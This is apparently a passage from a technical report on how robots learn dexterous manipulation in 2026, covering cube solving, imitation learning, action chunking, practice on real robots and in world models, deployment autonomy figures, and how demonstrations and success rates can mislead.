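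The hand completed 297 of 300 separate turns and solved all ten cubes it attempted, in an average of 137 seconds. During those ten solves, four of the 185 planned turns failed, a success rate of 97.8%. OpenAI's best policy had almost the same rate per step but completed the full sequence in only two of ten trials. If any failed turn had ended the attempt, a 97.8% success rate would have given the hand only about a 2% chance of solving all ten cubes. The hand succeeded because the system looked at the cube after each sequence, corrected its alignment and planned again.

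The comparison favors the newer hand in some ways. Although it had only ten seconds for each turn in the separate tests, almost all its failures were timeouts, which are easy to recover from, whereas a dropped cube ended OpenAI's trials. Its cube also had printed markers for the cameras, and its fingers had touch sensors.

In October 2026, a team at ETH Zurich showed that a robot can solve a Rubik's cube without hands (Amiet, Sánchez-Blanco Repgen and colleagues, 2026, *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot*). The robot has four legs, and the cube is 40 cm wide and weighs 4.6 kg. The robot tips the cube over with one front foot. To turn a layer, it pins the bottom of the cube with one foot and pushes the upper layers with the other. The team trained the robot's policies in simulation, randomizing friction, weight and starting positions.

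Unlike OpenAI's hand, this robot starts with a cube in an unknown state. It walks around the cube, flips it once and reads all 54 coloured squares. Outdoors, it classified 98.7% of the squares correctly, but a single mistake can ruin the plan. If errors were independent, a single reading of all 54 squares would be free of mistakes only about half the time. The robot therefore combines readings from several viewpoints, and none of the combined results contained a mistake.

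The robot solved the cube in all three attempts, each in eight to nine minutes. In separate trials, both kinds of flip succeeded 15 times out of 15, but turns succeeded only 13 times out of 15 in one direction and 10 out of 15 in the other. Most of the failures were turns that went too far. During the solves, the jolt when the cube landed after a flip usually pushed slightly misaligned layers back into place, so small errors didn't build up. Each solve took about 30 steps, including walking to another side of the cube, compared with 43 for OpenAI's scramble, so the cubes were probably less thoroughly scrambled. With only three attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 29%.

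### What a solved cube is evidence of

Motors, grippers and feet can all solve a cube, so solving one is poor evidence that a robot is dexterous. Solving it with one hand and no table is better evidence, because the hand has to shift the cube within its grip while using some of the same fingers to turn its faces. OpenAI's hand did this at least some of the time. But a cube is rigid, dry and hard to break, so the hand could squeeze much harder than it needed to, and a robot that can solve a cube may still crush a paper cup.

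The experiment is stronger evidence about learning. It showed that a policy could learn a delicate skill in simulation and use it on a real hand it had never controlled, without an accurate model of either the hand or the cube. This weakens any version of the route claim that requires practice with a physical body, though the policy did practise with a simulated one. The experiment doesn't show that 13,000 years of practice is necessary. Liang and colleagues had an easier task, since two fingers held the cube still, but they trained their policy's movements on only about 30 minutes of successful turns by a person operating the hand remotely.

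A solved cube is weakest as evidence of generality. Automatic domain randomization varied the cube's size, the friction and gravity, but the task stayed the same. OpenAI trained a separate policy for the simpler task of turning a plain block with the same hand. The cube policy could adapt to a rubber glove because the glove changed how the fingers gripped, and the policy had been trained with many kinds of grip. It had no way to learn what to do with a jar or a shoelace, and the solver that chose its moves works only on Rubik's cubes.

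## How robots learn to manipulate objects

OpenAI's robot hand could learn to manipulate a cube in simulation partly because a cube keeps its shape. Simulators are less accurate with cloth, so developers teaching a robot to fold shirts usually begin with recordings of people folding them. The robot learns to copy the recorded movements, then improves through corrections and practice.

### Recording a person folding a shirt

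In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely. In one common method, the person moves a second set of arms, called leader arms, by hand, and the robot's arms copy them. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, a guide to free robot-learning software, divides the process into four steps: operate the robot, record the data, train a policy and run it.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a report from Physical Intelligence, describes a folding robot with two arms, each with six joints and a two-fingered gripper. Its inputs are the positions of the joints and grippers and images from three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist. A recording pairs these inputs with the operator's commands 50 times a second, so a 200-second fold provides 10,000 examples, each with 14 commanded numbers. None of the inputs measures touch, so the policy has no direct measurement of how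 hard the cloth pulled.

The number of demonstrations a robot needs depends on what its policy has already learned. *ALOE* (2026) starts from a pretrained model and adds 150 demonstrations of folding. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) describes a two-armed robot with a 90% success rate. The project used more than 100 hours of demonstrations from eight two-armed set-ups, according to an announcement shared by Hugging Face co-founder Thom_Wolf.

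Operators work at different speeds and make mistakes, and a policy can learn the mistakes too. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the laundry demonstrations, and on all of them. Adding the poorer demonstrations could make a model worse if it was trained without labels for speed and quality, but models trained with labels kept improving because they could learn from sloppy folds and still produce careful ones on request.

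### Copying the operator

In its simplest form, imitation learning adjusts the policy to minimise this loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>t</sub>)

Here o<sub>t</sub> is what the robot sensed at moment t, a<sub>t</sub> is what the operator did next, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network. π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the policy assigned to the operator's action. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training lowers the loss by making the policy assign higher probabilities to the operator's actions.

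The training loss measures errors only in situations that appear in the recordings. Once the robot is running, its own movements determine what it sees next. If the gripper lands a centimetre to the left of a sleeve, the next image differs slightly from the recorded ones, the next movement is a little worse, and the robot drifts further from anything the operator demonstrated.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, analyse how quickly this can go wrong. Suppose the policy makes an error of ε in each movement even when it is on course, and that being off course by e adds a further error of e to the next movement. The position error then grows from e to:

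e + (e + ε) = 2e + ε

After n movements, the error can reach (2<sup>n</sup> − 1)ε. If ε is a tenth of a millimetre, the robot could be about 10 cm off after ten movements.

Action chunking reduces this growth. The policy predicts the next k actions from a single observation, and the robot performs them all without making another observation. Every movement in the chunk has the same error, e + ε, so the position error grows from e to (k + 1)e + kε over the chunk. A robot that starts on course and makes ten movements in one chunk ends up 1 mm off, compared with 10 cm if it makes a new observation before each movement.

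These are worst cases, and real policies often correct small deviations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking prevents deviations from growing exponentially when small disturbances die out by themselves. Many robot arms meet this condition because a fast controller keeps pulling each arm towards its commanded position.

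On 90 simulated tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found that chunking raised the average success rate from 68.9% to 89.2%. A policy that produced one action at a time from a slightly outdated observation averaged 94.0%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using observations made before errors had built up. Outdated observations also help with pauses. An operator who has just gripped a drawer handle may wait a moment before pulling, and a policy given only the current image has no information about how long the wait has lasted.

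On a harder task, hanging up a tool, chunking succeeded 75.2% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the policy with outdated observations and 28.0% for the ordinary one. Lazzati and colleagues think chunking also helps because the policy learns to predict each action from many earlier moments, which makes it behave like a group of models whose errors partly cancel out.

However, the robot can't react while performing a chunk of actions. The π0.7 model predicts 50 steps at a time, and the robot performs 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new prediction. Those steps take 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most of the model's robots, which is fast enough to handle a shirt on a table but too slow to catch a slipping glass.

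### Learning to recover

Chunking doesn't help much when the gripper misses the cloth. *FoldBack* (2026) describes a robot that closes its gripper, lifts nothing and continues to the next fold, which fails because the shirt is in the wrong position. This failure is typical of pure imitation and easy to recognise, because the arms keep moving without pause while the shirt stays where it was. Other failures that ALOE penalises include picking up several layers, shaking the shirt repeatedly and starting to fold before the shirt is flat.

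FoldBack adds a check for failed grasps, so the robot can recover before it moves on. In tests on 33 garments of six types, FoldBack successfully folded 75.2%, almost 30 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

Another remedy is to collect corrections. An operator watches the robot work, takes over when it makes a mistake, and adds the correction to the training data. The policy then gets examples from the situations its own errors lead to. However, corrections require an expert's time. Amin and colleagues also found that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts are inconsistent, and that their corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed.

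Engineers can also capture recoveries in the original recordings by adding small random disturbances to the expert's movements, so that the data shows how the expert gets back on course. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, this worked about as well on a simulated running robot as more complicated methods that require repeated corrections from the expert.

### Inside a vision-language-action model

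A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model that also outputs movements. In π0.7, which has about five billion parameters, the main parts work as follows:

1. A vision encoder converts images from up to four cameras into lists of numbers. It also processes up to six earlier frames per camera, taken a second apart, which give the model a short memory.
2. The text input states the task, such as "fold the shirt", and can add the current sub-step and the desired speed and quality.
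3. A pretrained vision-language network, Google's Gemma 3, combines the images, the text and the positions of the robot's joints.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the larger network's internal states to produce the next 50 actions.

The action expert works by flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement in a few steps. When demonstrations differ, a model that predicts the movement directly can average them. If half the operators fold the left sleeve first and half the right, the averaged movement reaches for the middle of the shirt. Flow matching can produce one movement or the other. Lazzati and colleagues found little variety of this kind in their own policies, which used diffusion, a closely related method, so this advantage may matter less in practice than in theory.

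During training, the software takes a recorded chunk of actions A and mixes it with random noise ω:

A<sup>η</sup> = ηA + (1 − η)ω

The mixture is pure noise at η = 0 and the operator's movement at η = 1. The action expert f receives the mixture, images and text, and learns to predict ω − A, the difference between the noise and the movement.

To produce a new movement, the model starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a fraction of the predicted difference. With five steps, the fraction is 0.2, and one denoising step is:

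A<sup>η+0.2</sup> = A<sup>η</sup> − 0.2 f(A<sup>η</sup>, images, text)

Suppose the correct angle for one joint is 0.8 radians and the random starting value is −0.2. A perfect prediction of the difference is −0.2 − 0.8 = −1.0. The first of five steps subtracts a fifth of this difference, which changes the value to −0.2 + 0.2 = 0, and the other four steps bring it to 0.8. The model does this for every joint and all 50 time steps at once. Its predictions are imperfect, so it makes a new one at each of the five steps.

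### What images and text from the web contribute

A vision-language network has learned to connect the word "collar" with collars in pictures, but it has not learned to control a robot. The clearest evidence of what its knowledge adds comes from the π0.5 experiment. Leaving out web data made the robot worse at following instructions in unfamiliar situations, but leaving out data from other robots in other homes did far more harm. The experiment removed only part of the web's contribution, since the network still started from a pretrained vision-language model.

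Figure's Helix 2.5 succeeded in more than half of its trials in unfamiliar homes, even without web pretraining. But those trials involved only three chores, where a broad vocabulary helps little.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement accompanying the technical paper, gives an example where web knowledge may have helped a robot. Told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person described each step. The company found only two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from an outside dataset. It thought the knowledge probably came from both robot data and web pretraining, but didn't test this by removing the web data.

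### Practice on the real robot

A policy that only imitates has little chance of becoming faster or more reliable than its teachers. Reinforcement learning lets it improve on them, but it needs a way to tell which movements helped. Amin and colleagues gave the robot a reward of −1 for every time step and a large penalty for failing. A second network, the value function, learned to estimate how many steps remained until the shirt was folded. The advantage of a series of N actions is then:

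A = (rewards over N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the value function estimates that 2,000 steps remain when the robot starts flattening a sleeve and 1,800 remain when it finishes. If flattening takes 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 1,800 + 2,000 = 150. If the robot instead spends 50 steps grasping at air and the estimate stays at 2,000, the advantage is −50. The training software labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The policy learns from both kinds of action, and the engineers request positive ones when the robot is in use.

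This method can correct a specific mistake. Amin and colleagues positioned a shirt so that the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 practice attempts each, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. With a mix of T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of practice without human corrections increased successful folds per hour by 50%.

*ReCal-VLA* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot's performance on ordinary T-shirt folding before and after practice. Trained by imitation alone, the robot succeeded on 29 of 50 test shirts (58%). After 160 practice attempts, which took about 12 hours, it succeeded on 43 of 50 (86%). An improvement this large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the team trained the policy only once.

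The robot makes four attempts from the same starting position, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average, so the method doesn't need a value function. If all four succeed or all four fail, the policy learns nothing from them. Assuming independent attempts, this happens to about 14% of groups when the success rate is 58% and about 55% when it is 86%, so practice becomes less informative as the robot improves.

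Practice also requires a policy that succeeds at least occasionally, a person to put the shirt back after each attempt, and a reliable way to judge the result. The robots in Amin and colleagues' experiments rarely try anything very different from what they already do, so they are better at refining a method of folding than at discovering a new one.

A robot with a poor value function usually improves slowly. In *ViVa* (2026), a policy folded 50% of shirts after imitation. Two rounds of practice raised that to 70% with one value function and 90% with another that the developers had built from a video-generating model. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests few test attempts.

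In *Learning to Fold*, Larchenko (2026) used one network as both the policy and the value function. It predicted actions, progress and the chance of success, so it could also detect failures while the robot was working. The system came first of 62 teams in the simulated round of a folding contest and second in the final, which used real robots. Larchenko also used human corrections and many other techniques, but ran too few controlled comparisons to show which of them mattered.

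### Learning from videos of people

Video of people folding laundry is much cheaper than teleoperation, but it doesn't include a<sub>t</sub>, the robot command used in the imitation loss. To make up for this, developers can use software to track the person's hands, then treat the wrist's position as a target for the gripper and the gap between finger and thumb as its opening. Software can also track points on the cloth, and the robot can be trained to move them the same way. Other projects use video only to improve how the network represents scenes. Some avoid the problem by having people work with a hand-held version of the robot's gripper.

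These methods need a lot of video, often hundreds of thousands of hours, and usually some robot data. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that models begin to transfer skills from human video to robots as developers pretrain them on larger and more varied datasets.

A robot trained on videos of people handling cloth is most likely to fail when it tries to grasp the cloth. It may reach for the correct hem but miss the fabric or pinch two layers instead of one, because the videos show where the person's fingers went but not what they felt. A gripper may also need to approach the cloth differently from a hand.

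The right approach can differ between robots. Physical Intelligence's operators had recorded folding on a small two-armed robot, often tilting the gripper to press the cloth against the table. When Ai and colleagues used the model π0.7 to control a larger, heavier robot for which it had no laundry data, the robot grasped the cloth from directly above, which suited its longer arms. It folded shirts successfully 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators who were folding with that robot for the first time. The model had evidently learned something about folding that didn't depend on one robot's movements.

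### Predicting the results of actions

The methods described so far train a policy to choose actions directly. A world model instead predicts what will happen after a given action, and a robot can use the predictions to plan.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. It predicts missing parts of a video as an abstract summary, so it doesn't have to get every thread of a shirt right. Meta then trained a version that takes actions into account, using less than 62 hours of robot video. Given a picture of the goal, the system plans as follows:

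1. It summarises the current camera image and the goal image as lists of numbers.
2. It generates many possible sequences of actions and predicts the summary that each would lead to.
3. It keeps the sequences whose predicted results are closest to the goal, then generates and tests variations of them.
4. The robot performs the first action of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

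V-JEPA 2 could pick up and place objects in laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. Folding a shirt this way would be harder, because prediction errors accumulate over a long plan. But a planner that looks only a few movements ahead might skip the necessary step of flattening a crumpled shirt, because flattening makes the shirt larger and so less like the compact, folded shirt it is meant to produce.

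Intermediate goals can solve this. In π0.7, an image generator produces pictures of what the cameras should see at the end of the current sub-step, such as a shirt lying flat. It makes new pictures when the sub-step changes or after four seconds. The pictures show details that are hard to put into words, such as where to grip the cloth, while the policy still chooses the actions. Adding the pictures significantly improved folding on the larger robot.

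A world model can also give a policy somewhere to practise. Chang and colleagues used one that generates video of the shirt in response to the policy's actions, starting from a real image, while another network judges whether the fold succeeded. Its developers had trained it on demonstrations from many robots, and Chang and colleagues added their own recordings of folding. They compared several mixtures of real and generated practice:

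| Practice after imitation | Attempts on the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58% |
| World model only | 0 | 68% |
| Robot only | 160 | 86% |
| Equal mixture | 80 | 84% |
| Adjusted mixture | 44 | 84% |

The generated video gradually drifts from what a real shirt would do, and the policy can learn tricks that work only in the video. This shows up as a gap between predicted and actual success. On one set of simulated tasks, a policy that practised only in a world model appeared to succeed about 85% of the time but actually succeeded 69%.

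Chang and colleagues adjusted the mixture by replaying recorded robot actions in the world model and comparing the predicted outcomes with the real ones. The closer the match, the more weight they gave the generated attempts and the fewer real attempts the robot had to make. The difference between 84% and 86% is one shirt in 50, so generated practice replaced almost three-quarters of the robot's real attempts with little or no loss of reliability.

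## What robots can do with their hands in 2026

A robot's success rate means little without knowing how hard the task was, how familiar it was, and how many times the robot tried. For example, one robot folded 43 of 50 T-shirts in a laboratory, while another finished 237 of 420 household chores in homes it had never entered. The second robot's lower success rate doesn't show that it is less capable.

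The table lists results for which developers published the number of attempts, ordered roughly from the simplest handling to the most delicate. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if the attempts were independent.

| Task | Team or method | Successes | Range | Setting or preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects | MG-Grasp | 35 of 40 | 73–96% | Reconstructed objects from a few images |
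| Folding T-shirts | Chang and colleagues | 43 of 50 | 73–94% | Practised on the real robot |
| Tidying, folding towels and making beds | Figure | 237 of 420 | 52–61% | 30 unfamiliar homes |
| Putting a peg in a hole | Lee and colleagues | 13 of 20 | 41–85% | Trained on demonstrations of the task |
| Turning one layer of a small cube | Liang and colleagues | 297 of 300 | 97–99.8% | Trained on turns by a remote operator |

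Success rates don't fall as the tasks get more delicate. Turning the cube takes the most finger skill but has the highest rate, partly because the hand had to learn only one movement with one kind of object. Figure's chores take little finger skill, but every home was different. Familiarity evidently matters at least as much as dexterity. The range for Figure is too narrow, since attempts in the same home share lighting and furniture, and there were only 30 homes.

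### From picking things up to turning them in the hand

Picking and placing is the most dependable skill. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a new vision-language-action model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable, with better dexterity and reliability. In a trial with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz, the model controlled the hands and arms of Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2, while a second model tracked the workflow. Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate for picking and packing (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026).

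That percentage is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. With 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could be as low as 80%, while with 960 in 1,000 it is almost certainly above 94%. The definition of one operation also matters. If a kit contains ten parts and the robot handles each correctly 96% of the time, with no chance to fix mistakes, about two-thirds of kits will be complete.

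If delicate handling is a strength of Google's models, it is a newer one. The previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, could control a humanoid's whole body and let robots work as a team, but its dexterity still lagged as of July, according to *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026).

Robots fold cloth less dependably. In the best-known comparison with people, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 matched ten experienced remote operators at folding shirts, scoring 80% against their 80.6%. Neither the model nor the operators had practised folding shirts with that heavy robot, and each operator had three attempts with no warm-up. Every shirt started flat on the table. The result shows that the model could do this task about as well as people trying it remotely for the first time, but it doesn't show that the robot folds as reliably as a person using their own hands.

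The comparison is also imprecise. With 30 attempts, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from 61% to 92%. The operators' 80.6% doesn't correspond to any whole number of successes out of 30, so it must be more than a simple count. Ai and colleagues also measured the average share of the task each side completed, and on that measure the operators were slightly ahead, with 90.9% against 85.6%.

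Some robots can use simple tools, at least ones they have trained with. π0.7 can slice a zucchini, peel vegetables and make a peanut butter sandwich. Ai and colleagues scored these tasks by points instead of counting successes. The sandwich is worth nine points, including some for spreading the peanut butter, cutting all the way through and being neat, so a robot that earned eight on every attempt would score 89% without ever making a perfect sandwich. The zucchini knife was on a lanyard, unlike most kitchen knives. *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era*, in The Information, complains that robots struggle to chop vegetables and untangle cables. These results are compatible with that complaint, because slicing one vegetable with a familiar knife is much easier than chopping whatever is in the fridge.

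Robots have given more striking demonstrations with improvised tools. Researchers at Generalist taught a robot running GEN-1.5 to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana flat against the table and swept with it. When given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks on with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. 极客公园 reports that nobody had taught it to use the banana or the dustpan for this task. One good run proves that such behaviour is possible, but a buyer would also want to know how often the robot fails.

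Factory arms have welded car bodies to within a fraction of a millimetre for years because every part arrives in a known place. A learned policy that has to find the parts itself is much less reliable at assembly with tight fits, judging by the 13 successes out of 20 with the peg. DYNA-2 did better at turning the key of a lockbox, with a 90% success rate, but that rate is for a single lock. A video shows the new Atlas hand threading a small nut onto a bolt, but there is no published success rate.

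In-hand manipulation is reliable only in narrow cases such as the cube. Many of the best general models run on robots that lack the fingers for it. Every robot in the π0.7 experiments had simple grippers with two parallel jaws, which can hold a pen but can't easily roll it into a writing position. Atlas can move two golf balls around in its palm, but again the evidence is a video. So the robots that can do the widest range of tasks are still mostly not the ones with the most skilful fingers.

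### Familiar tasks and new ones

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. On new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has no training data for them, it succeeds 60–80% of the time. This is remarkable without specific training, but it means that π0.7 fails at least twice as often as it does on tasks in its training data.

Even its developers can't always tell which tasks are new, because their dataset is so large that it may contain related skills nobody remembers recording, as with the two air fryer recordings.

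The air fryer also shows how much the wording of an instruction can matter. In one early experiment the robot succeeded 5% of the time. After the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task, it succeeded 95% of the time, the researcher Lucy Shi says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. The robot could evidently make all the necessary movements from the start, so its first score understated its manual skill. The second score also reflected planning that people had done.

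Some of that planning can be automated. After people had coached the robot through a task several times, Ai and colleagues trained a second policy on the coaches' instructions. The robot could then do the task alone about as well as with a coach. Without such preparation, it still has difficulty carrying out a complicated task from one general command, according to Digital Today's *physical intelligence unveils pi 0 7 new robot brain*.

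Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, for tasks such as putting things away or wiping up a spill. It followed a high share of the instructions and did much better than earlier models. But counting instructions followed is more generous than counting scenarios completed. At 90% per instruction, for example, a robot would complete only 53% of the six-step scenarios.

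π0.7 can also make a double espresso, from tamping the coffee to putting the cup on its saucer, using equipment it has trained with. Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's home. π0.7 has done something close to both parts of the test, making coffee and working in an unfamiliar home, but in separate experiments, and combining them is harder than either. The robot would have to find the coffee and work out how to use an unfamiliar machine, and there may be no one to correct mistakes such as not putting a cup under the spout.

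### Robots at work

Companies already pay for robots that handle varied objects, usually with people ready to take over remotely. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two companies using its π0.6 model. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Weave's robots fold customers' clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports 92% autonomy for the laundry robot and a packing speed of 165 items an hour, or about 22 seconds per item.

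Weave measures autonomy as a share of total time rather than a success rate, so two robots with the same figure can need help at very different rates. If Ultra measures its 96.4% the same way, a person would control the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If each intervention took ten seconds, there would be 104 of them, or one for every 13 items at 165 items an hour. If each took a minute, there would be 17, or one for every 76 items.

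The percentage is more useful for estimating labour costs. A robot that needs help 8% of the time could in principle share one remote operator with 11 others, but their problems would often coincide. If ten such robots needed help independently of one another, two or more would need it at once about 19% of the time. If each needed help only 3.6% of the time, that would fall to about 5%. Small gains in autonomy can therefore greatly increase the number of robots one person can look after.

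These robots also improve on the job. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in its pretraining, repeated missed grasps fell by 42% and interventions per load of laundry fell by half. Each intervention provides a new training example, which helps explain why companies put robots to work before they are fully reliable.

By October, more companies were adapting the models to their own machines. Partners featured in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) include a company with an autonomous wheel loader in Utah and Almond, whose robot smooths the edges of parts for more robots like itself. Almond spent four days improving the model for this task. Most of these robots depend on a model running in a remote data centre, and some had trouble with their network connections. Losing the connection may be tolerable in a warehouse, but it is more serious when a robot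 is holding hot oil.

Robots' speed is often less impressive than their endurance. The robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours took up to 102 seconds per napkin. A person could fold them several times faster, though not for 24 hours without a break.

### What contests measure

Contests make it harder for companies to choose their own conditions, but many contests don't measure dexterity. At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than any human ever has. The winner a year earlier took 21.5 seconds. *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Asséo and Candelon, 2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra then crashed into the padded barrier behind the finish because it couldn't stop.

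In a new tug-of-war event, two robots on each side had to sense changes in the rope's tension and coordinate with each other, without remote control. *Robots rapidly adapt to real-world tasks* (贺, 2026) reports that the winners in the lightweight class, from the company Yobotics, had programmed their robots' hands to grip as hard as possible. One palm faced up and the other down to keep the rope from slipping. This was a clever solution, but handling a wine glass requires the opposite skill of using no more force than necessary.

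The Games also showcased finer work. China Daily's video *Hands off! Do robots do it all by themselves?* (2026), published during the event, presents robots with dexterous hands that work without human intervention. The accompanying text gives no times or failure counts, so it can't be used to compare the robots with people or with each other.

A good contest of robot dexterity would give every team the same unfamiliar objects, a fixed number of attempts and a time limit, and would publish the failures. The folding contest in which Larchenko's system came second on real robots was closer to this than a race or a tug-of-war. Physical Intelligence's "Robot Olympics" included some suitable tasks, such as turning a shirt the right way out, but the company was both organiser and competitor. According to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*, one robot's gripper was too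 wide for a shirt-sleeve event, a problem that better software couldn't have fixed.

### How a demonstration can mislead

A genuine video of a robot can still mislead, most seriously when a person is controlling the robot from outside the frame. Changing the scene unexpectedly won't expose this, because a human operator will usually cope with surprises better than the robot's own software. It helps to know whether anyone could control the robot during the recording and, if so, when they did. Spoken coaching should count as help too.

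Selected takes are harder to spot because nothing in the successful take is faked. A robot that succeeds only 5% of the time has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts, so a crew that keeps filming can make it look perfect. To judge a video, viewers need to know how many attempts there were and whether the company decided which ones would count before it saw the results. Long, continuous recordings help, such as those Physical Intelligence published of Ultra's full shift and Weave's laundry, although a company can still choose to show its best day.

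Preparing the scene before filming can remove most of a task's difficulty. A shirt may already be flat, or a cup may be exactly where it was in training. eWeek notes that success at such tasks can depend on the lighting, an object's position or a sponge that is slightly too wet. A demonstration is therefore easier to judge when viewers know who chose the objects and the room, whether the robot had practised with them, and what happens when someone moves the cup 20 cm to the left. A visitor will learn more by bringing their own cup than by watching ten repetitions with the company's.

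Sped-up video is the simplest problem to detect. Physical Intelligence labels the wheel loader's video as running at twice normal speed and Almond's as running at normal speed, and any company can do the same. If a video has no label, a clock, a person walking past or a dropped object may reveal its speed. A solid object takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, but only 0.11 seconds in video played at four times normal speed. Buyers should ask how long the whole job takes, including resets and failed grasps, and how long a person takes to do the same job.

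Independent testing would answer many of these questions, but Digital Today reports that Physical Intelligence's researchers have said outside verification is difficult because robotics lacks a unified standard benchmark, so they compared π0.7 with the company's own specialised models. Some shared tests exist, and 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reports that the leading model on one, RoboDojo-Sim, scored just 36.05.

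### When robots might do the housework

Forecasts for household robots range from the near future to several decades away, and most forecasters have money or a reputation at stake. Brooks, who thinks it is fantasy to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades, runs a company that makes a different kind of robot. 1X is already taking orders for NEO, so it benefits if customers believe a home robot can be useful now, with a remote expert handling the difficult jobs.

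Asséo and Candelon are between these positions. They expect robots to handle objects on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and provide general help at home within 10 to 15. The order makes sense, because a factory has a fixed layout while every home is different and people leave things in unexpected places. They give little evidence for the exact dates. Asséo invests in physical AI and helps sell robots in Europe, including those of the Chinese maker AgiBot, while Candelon is a partner at a private equity firm. Those interests would usually favour optimism, so their long estimate for household help is more credible than their short one for factories.

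The robots' developers tend to emphasise progress. Kong Deran, an engineer at Yobotics, said that the hands her team used in the tug-of-war could soon have practical uses, and that household robots will need capable hands. Gripping a rope is a small part of what such hands would have to do. Ted Xiao, who previously worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, called GEN-1.5's ability to attempt a task after one demonstration a "holy grail" of robotics and said it reminded him of first using GPT-3. If the comparison is apt, it should also temper expectations, because GPT-3 was impressive but often wrong, and was useful mainly to people who checked its work.

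Physical Intelligence says that real-world applications "are not easy" and that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each need an entire company. This is frank, but it also fits the company's plan to supply the model that all those companies use. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion, despite having no revenue.

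Part of the disagreement is about what would count as a household robot. Weave already provides something close to a machine that folds laundry while a remote worker watches for mistakes. A machine that does whatever its owner asks, unsupervised, needs to be far more reliable. If it did ten chores a day at the 56% success rate of Figure's robots on three chores, it would fail more than four times a day. At 90% it would fail about once a day, and at 99% about once every ten days. A failure every ten days might be acceptable if it were a badly folded towel, but not if it were a gas burner left on.

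## Why high perception scores do not bring skilled hands

By late 2026, vision-language models could answer most questions about where things are in a room, but robots that used such models still often failed to pick those things up. Researchers test the two abilities differently, and a high score on one is weaker evidence of the other than it seems.

### Questions about space

VSI-Bench, a widely used test, has over 5,000 questions about videos of indoor rooms. *Chain-of-Spatial-Thoughts* (2026) lists its eight question types, which include counting objects, judging distances and planning routes. A typical question might ask how many metres apart the sofa and the table are. Marks for numerical answers depend on relative error, so an answer of 2.1 m gets most of the marks when the true distance is 2 m.

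*SpatialSpeak* (2026) reported a score of 73.0 out of 100 in September, just ahead of 72.6 for its closest rival, and *SpatialMind* (2026) reported 72.3 in November. Models may earn some of these points through general knowledge, because a model that has learned that desks are usually about 1.5 m wide can estimate a desk's width without using the video. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) therefore also tested its models on a version of the test designed to remove such shortcuts. They still scored higher than the best commercial models did on the ordinary version, so shortcuts probably don't explain all the recent progress.

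ERQA, a test from Google, has 400 multiple-choice questions, some of which require following an object through a video. Guessing works fairly well because many questions offer only two answers. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence made a harder test, *ERQA+*, with 800 questions, including some that require ordering and counting objects. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, scored 66.0% on ERQA and 57.3% on ERQA+, but only 37.9% on the ERQA+ questions about relative distance. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's newer robotics model leads on ERQA.

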